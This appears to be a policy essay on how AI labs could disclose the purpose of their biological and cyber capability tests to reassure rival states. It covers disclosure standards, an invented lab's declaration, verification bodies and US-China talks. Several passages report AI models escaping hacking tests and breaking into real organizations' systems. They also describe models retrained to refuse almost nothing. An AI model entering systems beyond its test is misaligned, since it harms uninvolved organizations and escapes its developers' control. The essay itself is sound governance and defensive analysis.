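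Some omissions changed what readers would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini's scores with those of its own earlier models but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the expert scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, with one right answer per question. SecureBio later gave both models the standard version and found an improvement that the easier version had not shown, with o3 scoring 44% to o1's 35%.

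No lab met the remaining seven criteria. Among other things, the labs gave no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no clear statement of what evidence would have changed their conclusions. Reed and colleagues suggest that labs may have worried about helping attackers, leaking test questions into training data, or giving away commercially useful methods.

The study covers only three reports, all older than the standard, so it should not be used to grade the labs today. At least one lab has since shown that more detail on elicitation is practical. In its May 2026 report on Code World Model, Meta listed the settings and opening instructions it used and the 15-minute limit on each hacking attempt. Disclosing this was easier for Meta than it would be for some labs, because the model was fairly weak and anyone could download it.

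### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. The law states the legislature's reason: "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026, a dataset of safety rules). A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it is still unclear what would count as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

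The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Foreign governments may not see those frameworks. New York's governor signed a law similar to California's, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and its duties are due to begin in January 2027.

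These laws rely heavily on frameworks that are often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Fining a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to keep such phrases, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to consider something. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without explaining why, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible revision or an attempt to back out of a commitment.

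### Why a rigorous report says little about purpose

None of STREAM's 28 criteria concerns who ordered or paid for a test, who received the results, or what the lab kept afterward. That is reasonable for a standard meant to show whether a test was well documented. But a weapons program would also want rigorous tests, with good graders and a careful comparison with human experts, so a report could meet every criterion and be equally consistent with a defensive or an offensive purpose.

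Some outside testers already disclose some of the missing information. SecureBio accepts payment from companies for some assessments but not others, and states in every public report whether it was paid. It also says which versions of a model it could use and when its access was too limited to judge something properly. Labs could disclose similar details about their own tests.

### A model declaration

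The declaration below, for an invented company called Larkfield AI, adapts the Biological Weapons Convention's biodefense form to AI. The right-hand column, which would not appear on the form, explains what a lab with hostile aims would find hard to fake.

| Entry | What Larkfield declares for 2026 | What would be hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Larkfield tested four models, one of them unreleased, to decide what safeguards each needed. No customer or government ordered a test. | The wording is easy to fake, but the timing is harder. Most tests should lead to a release decision or a new safeguard that outsiders can see. |
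| **Funders** | The tests cost $9.2 million: $8.9 million from company revenue and $0.3 million from a charity. Larkfield also earned $40 million from government contracts for other work. | The figures must match audited accounts and the charity's own records. A government could still hide money for tests in the other contracts. |
| **Government recipients** | The US Commerce Department's testing center and Britain's AI Security Institute received full results for two models. A defense customer received only the public reports. | The British institute could contradict a false account of what it received. A secret recipient would stay silent, so leaving one out is easy. |
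| **Staff and contractors** | Thirty-one employees ran the tests, and four of them also work on government products. Two named contractors wrote questions and ran a trial. | Contractors and former employees know what they did, and a false story gets harder to maintain as more people are involved. |
| **Laboratory work** | Forty novices took part in one eight-week trial in a rented university laboratory. | The university, the suppliers and the participants have their own records. They would know nothing of a second, hidden laboratory. |
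| **Stand-ins** | The trial used a harmless virus, and the cyber tests used practice networks. In May, a model entered a real company's system by mistake. Larkfield told the company the next day. | Purchase records can confirm the virus, and the affected company can confirm the mistake. A weapons team would eventually need to work with a real pathogen. |
| **Safeguards changed** | Larkfield made three changes. For example, it retrained a filter in July after a test showed that the filter missed requests to evade DNA screening. | Outsiders can try the public model and see whether it refuses. A hostile lab could make the same change and keep an unprotected copy. |
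| **Test products kept** | Larkfield holds two models without safeguards, 4,100 questions and 60,000 transcripts. It found 11 software flaws and reported all of them to the software's owners. | The owners can confirm the reports they received. Nobody can confirm from outside how many copies of a file exist, or that there was no twelfth flaw. |

An entry is strongest when someone outside the company has a matching record. The change to the filter is especially good evidence that Larkfield does defensive work, because an outside tester could confirm it, as SecureBio did with the change to GPT-6.2 Astra. It is much weaker evidence that Larkfield does no offensive work, since a company can do both. The entries on government recipients and stored files are the weakest because, as with the Soviet Union's declarations, a dishonest author could mislead readers just by leaving something out.

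Company documents have misled people before. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. A declaration would not prevent such dishonesty, but it would commit a company to specific claims. A former employee can disprove the claim that no defense agency received full results much more easily than a general statement that the company tests its models for safety.

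The questions therefore need to be concrete. STREAM addressed the same problem by replacing vague questions, such as how the lab developed a test, with narrower ones, such as whether anyone independent had checked the answer key. A declaration should likewise require the name of each government body that received unpublished results, rather than a description of the company's policy on sharing them.

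Honest answers would embarrass some labs. If the Financial Times was right that Anthropic had engineers at the NSA adapting Mythos for offensive use, a truthful entry on staff or recipients might worry Beijing more than a blank one. The company might also be forbidden to mention the work. It could then write that it has a government recipient it is not allowed to name, which would at least keep readers from assuming it had none.

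This information is better published annually than at each model launch. METR (2026) found periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments tied to a single model's release. METR was discussing the risk that models act against their developers' wishes, but the argument applies at least as well to hidden weapons work, which would go on regardless of product launches. Anthropic could add a page like Larkfield's to its recurring risk report with little extra effort.

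### Reasons to withhold, and ways to handle them

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it creates information hazards, true information whose spread could help someone do harm. McCaslin and colleagues count among these hazards detailed information on how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, how to complete critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. Even a failed attempt can help an attacker by showing which approach to avoid. Labs should keep this material out of public reports, even if it might help explain a test.

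Redacting a test question removes the hazard but may not remove suspicion about why the lab asked it. The sample question in the STREAM paper asks for a detailed protocol for enhancing a trait of a pathogen, with the names of both blacked out. An attacker would learn very little from it, but a foreign official would see an American lab asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous and hiding which one. A lab that publishes such a question should explain beside it which threat the question represents and what decision depended on the answer.

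A summary is often enough for the public. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives results as broad comparisons. For example, models now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, and in 2025 they began to complete cyber tasks that typically need ten years' experience. Readers get a fair idea of the danger without seeing any test questions, but they can't check the results. In Amazon's study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues published enough for a specialist to criticize the design: who could take part, which stages each plan had to cover, the scales that graders used, and a shortened sample of the grading guide.

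Delaying publication works well when the danger is temporary. SecureBio published its account of GPT-6.2 Astra's weak refusals on December 2, after OpenAI had fixed them. A lab can similarly describe a software flaw once the owner has released a fix and users have had time to install it. But the human body can't be updated like software, and a method for making a virus more dangerous may be just as useful to an attacker in ten years. Labs should not promise to publish that kind of result later.

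Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold a test's methods than its purpose. Competitors can benefit from learning how a lab trains a model or gets the best performance out of it, but they gain much less from learning who funded a test or how many staff worked on it. Some customers will want their contracts kept private, but a lab can usually give a total for government work without revealing the price of each contract.

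The objection about rivals is harder to answer, because publishing a dangerous result also advertises a capability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It said it wanted to be transparent with the public and with people who work on safety and security. In September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models yet for cyber work, and cited tests including one named after Firefox 147, a version of a web browser used around the world. Defenders need such warnings, but they could also lead a foreign military to speed up its own work.

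Withholding test results would not avoid alarming rivals for long, since they can test a model themselves once it is public, and discovering an unannounced ability could alarm them more. A better compromise is to disclose the general level of ability and the protections added because of it, and to leave out rankings and boasts that only help to sell the model. The risk of alarming rivals is no reason to withhold facts about funding, recipients and safeguards, since these reveal nothing more about what the model can do.

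A lab can use a confidential annex, which STREAM already allows, for details that are important for judging a test but too dangerous or valuable to publish. The lab gives the annex to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in its public report. Reed and colleagues suggest that the outside body confirm that the testers followed good practice in elicitation. The same body could confirm entries in a declaration, such as the value of a secret contract or the name of a pathogen.

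An annex should have a public index, or labs could use the annex to hide anything awkward. For each item, the index would give a general description, the reason for withholding it, the bodies that have seen it, and the date when the lab will next consider releasing it. Larkfield's might list "names of three pathogens in a biology question set, withheld to avoid guiding attackers, seen by Britain's AI Security Institute, next review January 2028". A Chinese official who didn't trust the British institute's word could still use the index to ask about specific items.

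## Who could check the tests, and would a rival state believe them?

A confidential annex reassures only people who trust the body that read it, and Beijing may have little trust in a body that Washington trusts. The table compares six possible checkers, starting with the one closest to the lab.

| Checker | Practice in 2026 | What it sees | Who pays | Who would believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
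| **Paid contractors** | Nemesys Insights worked on trials for Amazon and Reflection AI. | Whatever the job requires, including participants' attack plans | The lab | The lab's managers and customers |
| **Independent nonprofits** | SecureBio tests biological skills. METR mainly tests what models can do on their own. | Models shortly before release, sometimes without safeguards | Mostly donors, though SecureBio charges for some work | Researchers and many Western officials |
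| **Government institutes** | The United States and Britain each have one. | Unreleased models, their safeguards, and secret intelligence about attackers | Taxpayers | The two governments and their allies |
| **International network of institutes** | Members compare methods and have run joint exercises. | Each other's methods, but not a lab's private files | Member governments | Members and countries friendly to them |
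| **A neutral body** | None tests models for dangerous capabilities. | Nothing yet | Many governments would have to share the cost. | Undecided governments, and perhaps rivals |
| **A rival's own experts** | They can test public models but have no official access to the labs' private tests. | Public models and published reports | Their own government | The rival |

### Checkers close to the lab

Contractors often see the most, because the lab needs them to do the work. They can also report unfavorable results, as Nemesys Insights did when it helped write the study that found material uplift from Amazon's model in the radiological field. But the lab writes the contract, can restrict what the contractor publishes, and can hire someone else next time. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but investors still rely on audits, partly because an auditor who signs false accounts can lose a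 license or face a lawsuit, risks that a contractor who tests an AI model usually doesn't face.

Nonprofits are freer to criticize. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks before launch and later published the weakness it had found. METR has said it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, although labs give it free access and computing credits. Both groups still depend on the labs' permission, and a lab that dislikes one report can be slow to grant access for the next. Both are American, so a Chinese official might see little difference between them and the companies they test.

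China has its own watchdogs. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Because this finding reflects poorly on Chinese industry, it gives American readers some reason to trust Concordia. SecureBio's criticism of American labs should likewise earn it some credibility in China.

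Government institutes, unlike the nonprofits, can compare a model's answers with secret intelligence about real attackers. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and tested Fable 5's safeguards. As a foreign body, Britain's AI Security Institute could contradict both an American lab and Washington. But Britain belongs to the Five Eyes alliance, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's electronic spying agency, GCHQ. Those ties might reassure Japan or Australia, but they would not reassure China or Russia.

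### Why the best-qualified checkers alarm rivals

Judging whether a transcript would help someone build a weapon requires knowing how such weapons work, and much of that knowledge is secret. Most people who have it and are cleared to discuss it work for security agencies. For example, Anthropic has tested its models for nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which also maintains America's nuclear warheads. Hardly anyone else could legally check the answers. Biology is less secretive, but experts in biological attacks tend to come from biodefense. Many of the best judges of hacking tools have worked for agencies that use them.

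CAISI's instructions make the problem worse. When the Commerce Department renamed the center in June 2025, it told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones, and to develop tests with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones. When Wang Lihong accused unnamed countries of concocting false test reports, he may well have meant reports like this one. Even if CAISI's findings were entirely right, Beijing would still doubt what it said about an American lab.

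The earlier arithmetic shows how little a distrusted checker's approval would reassure a rival. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab's tests conceal a weapons purpose. It expects CAISI to approve 95% of defensive labs, but also to cover for 90% of offensive ones. CAISI's approval would lower Beijing's estimate only to 9.5%. A mixed team that included Chinese experts might approve 90% of defensive labs and 40% of offensive ones, and its approval would lower the estimate to 4.7%. These numbers are invented, but any checker's approval is informative only to the extent that the checker would refuse it to an offensive lab.

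Accusations can be uninformative too. After touring American sites in 1991, the Soviet team claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons program in reserve. If its experts would have reported something like that whatever they saw, Moscow learned nothing from their report.

Splitting the checks between specialists and non-specialists would help. Only specialists can judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work, and many of them will have security connections. But an accountant can check who paid for a test, and an ordinary investigator can interview the staff and compare the list of recipients with email records. These checks also provide the best evidence of a test's purpose. Because they require no knowledge of weapons, the lab could give them to people a rival finds less threatening, such as a Swiss or Singaporean audit firm. CAISI could keep the technical work, where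 its expertise is hard to replace.

### Checkers further away

An international network of government AI institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. In the network's third joint exercise, in July 2025, members tested AI agents in several languages for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. They focused more on how to test well than on which model scored best.

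Beijing would probably regard the network as a group of countries friendly to the United States, but its findings could still matter to undecided governments. Kenya, for example, was on the UN Security Council in 2022 and abstained on Russia's proposal to investigate the laboratories in Ukraine. A lab that can point to a test Kenyan officials helped design has a better answer for such governments than one that can cite only the US government.

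No neutral body tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The nearest equivalent is the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*. About 30 governments, including China's, nominated experts for the first edition. The panel reviews published research but doesn't examine labs' files. China says it would like the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated that position in September, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

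A UN body would start with very little money and few qualified staff. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, almost as much as the Biological Weapons Convention's annual budget. The body would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as everyone else, so some of its inspectors would have worked for American labs or Western governments. It could reduce this problem by barring inspectors from cases that involve their own country. The inspectors could query a lab's models under managed access.

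A rival state would most readily believe its own experts, but they are the checkers a lab is least able to admit. Anthropic has turned down one Chinese request for a model, and export law might forbid the most useful disclosures anyway. American officials would also suspect these experts of trying to learn how to build a better model.

Rivals can check some things without permission, though. Anyone can download Beam and repeat Reflection AI's tests, and Chinese researchers could run public question sets on any model they can access. If the published scores hold up, the company's other statements become a little more believable, and if not, Beijing has a real reason for suspicion. These checks can't cover private versions of a model or show why a company tested it.

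Labs could copy a compromise from the chemical weapons treaty. A country that asks for a challenge inspection may propose an observer to accompany the international team. The host can refuse, but the final report records the refusal. At an AI lab, a Chinese observer could watch a neutral team check contracts and interview staff, without seeing the transcripts that export law covers.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

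Earlier official talks went badly. President Xi and the Biden administration agreed near San Francisco in 2023 to discuss AI risks, and their delegations met in Switzerland the next year. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that, according to four people who attended, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic.

Xi and President Trump agreed to try AI talks again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. By July, former American officials were promoting the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may help win support in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to say as little as possible.

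The first session took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23. China's Commerce Ministry said Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, and the two sides agreed to meet again by the end of November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xi's state visit to Washington ended that week, and both governments confirmed the arrangements.

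*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the U.S. and Chinese announcements together. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither mentions testing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders signed no formal AI agreement.

The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Neither Bessent nor He runs a security agency, so the arrangement avoids some of the suspicion that CAISI would attract. But they aren't experts on pathogens or hacking, and a quarrel about tariffs could stop the AI talks as well. The current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

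The incident channel could be useful to labs if the governments work out how to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Suppose a model escapes from a hacking test, as OpenAI's did in July, but this time breaks into a Chinese power company. The lab would have to notice, tell the US government, and persuade officials to admit the mistake to China before Chinese defenders concluded that the NSA was attacking. In the worst cases described in Lawfare, the two countries might have only minutes.

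China and the United States already have at least two crisis lines, a hotline from 1998 and a military link from 2008. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. An AI channel would need named people on duty at both ends to answer calls, and it would help if they had spoken to each other before.

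### Did the exchange on testing take place?

The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that by late October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next Trump-Xi meeting. On November 10, Bessent gave the clearest official indication that this cooperation might include safety tests. He said in a New York speech that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, a problem close to the one labs face.

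Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. The meeting was friendly, and Trump's opening remarks covered trade, farm goods and Iran, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). On AI, Trump argued that rules could slow innovation, and Xi wanted people to stay in control of the technology, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

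The next day, Bessent announced a different result, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. As reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not mention an exchange on testing, but he did say that American labs had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

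As of early December, there is no public sign that the exchange on testing has taken place or that the dialogue held its second session by the November deadline. Officials may have shared information privately, which could be useful to them but would not help anyone else learn what the tests are for. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, said before the May summit that China probably hoped the United States would distinguish between governing AI and containing China's technology, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. If American officials offer shared safety tests and impose new chip restrictions in the same week, Beijing will find it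 hard to separate the two.

### Measures that would not need a treaty

Most of the current ideas predate the latest talks. In early 2023, OpenAI and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on how AI developers and governments could reduce mistrust. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the participants' suggestions, which included crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, system cards, labels for the origin of AI-generated content, joint red-teaming and tabletop exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations.

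Nearly four years later, their record is mixed. Leading American labs routinely publish system cards. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline, but not on how to use it. Friendly governments conduct joint tests, but there is no public example of rivals doing so.

Later proposals are more specific about how to keep rivals talking. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the maritime consultations in which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. By that standard, the September dialogue's scope is too broad, since "risks and benefits" could cover almost anything. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* recommends a working group that starts by sharing information that each side loses little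 by sharing, then moves on to harder technical cooperation.

The three measures below would bear directly on dangerous-capability evaluations.

**Advance notice of tests.** In the 1975 Helsinki accords, the Soviet Union and the West agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion. China similarly notified Washington before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

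Labs test models constantly, so giving notice of every question set would be pointless. Notice makes more sense for laboratory trials, and for hacking tests in which an escaped model could reach the internet. Larkfield AI, the invented company, might tell a government contact that it will test a model on practice networks from March 3 to 14. The notice would list the internet addresses that an escaped model's traffic would appear to come from, and a phone number that someone answers at night. If a Chinese company then saw an attack from one of those addresses, its government could call before retaliating.

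But an intelligence service could abuse the system by attacking through a lab's declared addresses and calling the attack an accident. A lab that gives notice should therefore also promise to hand over records of what the model did. The two governments should keep the addresses confidential, or criminals would try to imitate them.

American and Chinese teams could both test a model that anyone can download, using questions about adeno-associated virus as a harmless stand-in for questions about dangerous viruses. Each team would try to get the best performance it could from the model, and then the two would compare scores and explain any differences. Neither side would need access to the other's secret models, and export law should cause less trouble if the questions used only published science.

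Taking part would be a weak signal of good intentions, because a team from a weapons program could do so without revealing anything. The main benefit is that the testers would get to know one another. An official who has to decide whether a model's escape was an accident could then call someone who understands such tests.

The two governments could agree on how to test for a danger without sharing their results. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends starting the official talks with how to test for extreme risks, and compares such tests to crash tests for cars. It also notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results similar to Anthropic's, so the two sides would already have something to build on. In unofficial meetings, scholars from both countries have suggested shared standards for testing whether AI could help synthesize biological hazards, according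 to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026).

Some methods are much safer to share than others. The two sides could discuss how to choose a human baseline, how many graders to use, and what score should prompt new safeguards. Elicitation is more sensitive, because a technique that draws out a model's best hacking for a test would do the same for an attacker. The exchange could cover what a tester must report about elicitation, such as the number of attempts and whether the model had tools, but leave out the instructions that worked best.

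If Beijing knew what a normal defensive test looked like, it would also have a better idea of what an abnormal one looked like.

### Lewis's case against an agreement

James Lewis, an analyst at the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, thinks calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are out of touch with reality. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, August 2026) set out three conditions: the parties must see the same threat, all agree that it needs action, and keep the number of participants small. National leaders must also support the effort. Lewis did not think governments were ready.

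Lewis's example of a shared threat is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened leaders in Washington and Moscow into decades of arms control. AI has produced nothing comparable. Still, *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, cites analysts who say both Trump and Xi worry about AI helping people design biological weapons or hack infrastructure, and China's officials no longer treat such dangers as theoretical. The two governments' fears overlap most where the attacker is a terrorist or a criminal. But each also fears being hacked by the other, so the condition of a shared threat is only partly met.

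Lewis's second condition is now partly out of date. He wrote on August 31 that China seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, but three weeks later it held a first session with the United States and agreed to another. That doesn't show that Beijing would accept limits, but Lewis's doubts now apply about equally to Washington, which has been at least as reluctant. Trump said in September that he was wary of new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and he argued against regulation again in Shenzhen.

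The third condition is the easiest to meet, since the September dialogue has only two parties. Lewis would also keep companies from taking part as equals, fearing that negotiations would turn into seminars. That is reasonable for a treaty, but the two sides need something close to a seminar for an exchange on testing, and the labs know far more about the subject than finance officials do. Company testers could join as technical advisers without a vote.

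Lewis mostly argues against a binding agreement, and he is probably right about that for now. The measures above require much less. In 2015, the United States and China agreed, without a treaty, not to steal each other's commercial secrets by hacking. Such thefts seemed to fall for a time, although American officials later accused China of violating the agreement. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) questioned whether either side would trust the other to follow AI security norms. But a notice or a joint exercise requires little trust, because a country loses little if the other side stops cooperating. Even R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which opposes any enforceable limit on American AI, supports talks and crisis channels.

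One of Lewis's own examples also supports more openness. In 1998, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. Lewis cites the attack to show how hard it is to verify such work from a distance, but a visit to the factory might have prevented the bombing.

His most useful warning for anyone drafting these measures is that definitions can favor one side. He writes that China used to propose arms limits with thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A rule requiring notice of tests on any model above a certain amount of computing power could similarly fall mostly on American companies, because they have more chips. It would be fairer to base the rule on what a test involves, such as giving a model without safeguards a possible route to the internet.

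## What should happen to the models, records, materials and software flaws that tests produce?

A test can leave behind material that would help an attacker, such as a model that refuses nothing or a list of unrepaired flaws in popular software. A rival can worry about this material whatever the lab's reasons for running the test. Careful handling reduces the amount of it and gives auditors something to check.

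| Test product | How it could look to a suspicious observer | Handling that would answer the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| **Models without safeguards, or trained for the test** | A weapon kept ready, since the lab removed the refusals on purpose | Make them only when the test needs them, set an expiry date, and require two organizations to unlock them |
| **Question sets and grading sheets** | A list of problems that a weapons program has to solve, sometimes with the answers | Use harmless subjects where possible, and give the rest to an outside custodian |
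| **Transcripts** | Attack plans that the lab commissioned | Lock up the dangerous passages and keep everything else for auditors |
| **Laboratory materials** | The beginnings of a pathogen collection | Use a harmless stand-in, and keep records of what the lab bought and destroyed |
| **Software flaws and working exploits** | An arsenal of ways into other people's computers | Report every flaw to someone who can repair it, and publish how many are still unreported |

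Most of these products stay dangerous for as long as the lab keeps them. But once the software's owner fixes a flaw and users install the update, nobody can exploit that flaw, including the lab.

### Ways to keep less

The simplest option is not to make a dangerous version of a model. Meta, for example, did not retrain Code World Model for malicious use. A lab has a good reason to make such a version mainly when an attacker could make one too. OpenAI judged that this was the case in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

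*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tested a downloadable model before its release. They made a version that almost never refused, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It was slightly ahead of other downloadable models on some biology tests. An internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached "High" in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then released the ordinary model, kept the retrained versions to itself and published only an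 outline of its methods.

OpenAI's effort to make a model as good as possible at biological and cyber attacks looks defensive only because it informed a decision about releasing the model's weights. The same training would be harder to justify for a model whose weights never leave the company, since an attacker would have to steal them first. Withholding the retrained weights protected the public, but a government that distrusts OpenAI would also want to know whether the files still exist.

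A lab can run a test with harmless stand-ins in place of the dangerous product. The INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* urge red teams to avoid laboratory checks that could create "genuinely dangerous biological constructs" and to develop safe proxy experiments. The endorsers include Tianjin University's biosafety center, Concordia AI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The recommendations are not binding, but an American lab that followed them could point to a rule that Chinese institutions have already endorsed. Stand-ins nearly solve the problem of what to do with laboratory materials, because the lab never holds anything it would have to hide or destroy.

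Hacking tests can use flaws that the software's owner has already fixed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report a test at Anthropic in which the model tried to exploit flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser that version 148 had fixed. It produced working exploits 181 times. These exploits could still hurt people who had not updated, but they become less useful to attackers as more people update.

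If a lab needs the dangerous product, it can limit how many copies it makes and how long it keeps them. Unlike the limits on nerve agents, a limit on copies cannot stop a lab that cheats. An honest lab should still set one, because fewer copies are easier to guard. Outsiders learn more from a time limit. If Larkfield AI, the invented company, says that it will destroy its two models that lack safeguards no later than a year after the release decision, it will have to explain itself if it still has them in the second year.

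A lab can also split custody of a model by encrypting it and dividing the key with an outside body, so that neither can unlock it alone. The outside body never has to see the weights. This suits a model that the lab may need again for a repeat test or an investigation, but it controls only the copies made under the arrangement. The choice of outside body also matters, because if CAISI held half the key, the Chinese government might conclude that the US government now had a say in when the model could run.

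### Can anyone prove that a file is gone?

Nobody can prove that every copy of a model has been erased. A lab could invite a witness to watch it erase one copy, and a hash recorded at the time of the test would confirm that it was the right file, but other copies might still exist. Chemical inspectors have a much easier job because nerve agent can't be copied like a file, so a batch that has been incinerated is gone.

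Destroying a model's encryption key is better than erasing its files one by one. If the lab only ever stored the model in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every stored copy useless at once, including copies the lab has forgotten. But a computer has to decrypt the model to run it, and an insider could have copied the decrypted version.

Even complete deletion would not remove the capability for long, because any lab that keeps the original model and its training tools can make a similar one. OpenAI, for example, made its version without refusals by further training a nearly finished model, and could do so again. Deletion therefore protects mainly against theft and casual misuse. It is weak evidence of intent, because a lab with hostile aims could erase one copy in front of a witness and lose very little. Its value as evidence comes mainly from accompanying facts, such as access logs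 and the number of employees who would know about a second copy.

### Keeping the evidence

Deleting everything destroys the proof of what the lab was doing. In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons with no inspectors present, and kept poor records. For more than a decade it could not show that they were gone, and in 2003 the United States invaded partly on the belief that it still had them. A lab that wiped its test files without a witness would have the same trouble answering a later accusation.

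Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a strong argument for keeping transcripts. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, in each of which a Claude model had entered a real organization's systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August, while assembling files for METR, the company discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as severe.

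Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the break-in. If the company had deleted its transcripts after each test, the victims might never have learned of it, and if one of them had later traced the attack to Anthropic, the company would have had no record of its instructions to the model.

But transcripts can be dangerous too, as the attack plans from Amazon's study show. The way out is to treat capability and evidence separately, since an auditor who wants to know why a lab ran a test seldom needs the most dangerous paragraph of the answer. Larkfield might follow these steps:

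1. During the test, it records the model's hash, the instructions testers gave, the names of everyone with access, and every copy made.
2. Once it has decided on safeguards, it erases all copies but one in front of a witness and puts the last under split custody.
3. It moves dangerous passages from the transcripts to an encrypted archive, leaving a note in each gap that describes what it removed.
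4. After the next yearly audit, it destroys the key to the last copy, unless an investigation is still open.
5. It keeps the remaining records for ten years and reports how many models, transcripts and archived passages it holds.

After the fourth step, no auditor can repeat the test on the original model, so later auditors would have to rely on the scores and on the word of earlier auditors. This loss is serious but tolerable, because the instructions, dates and recipients are better evidence of a test's purpose than the weights are.

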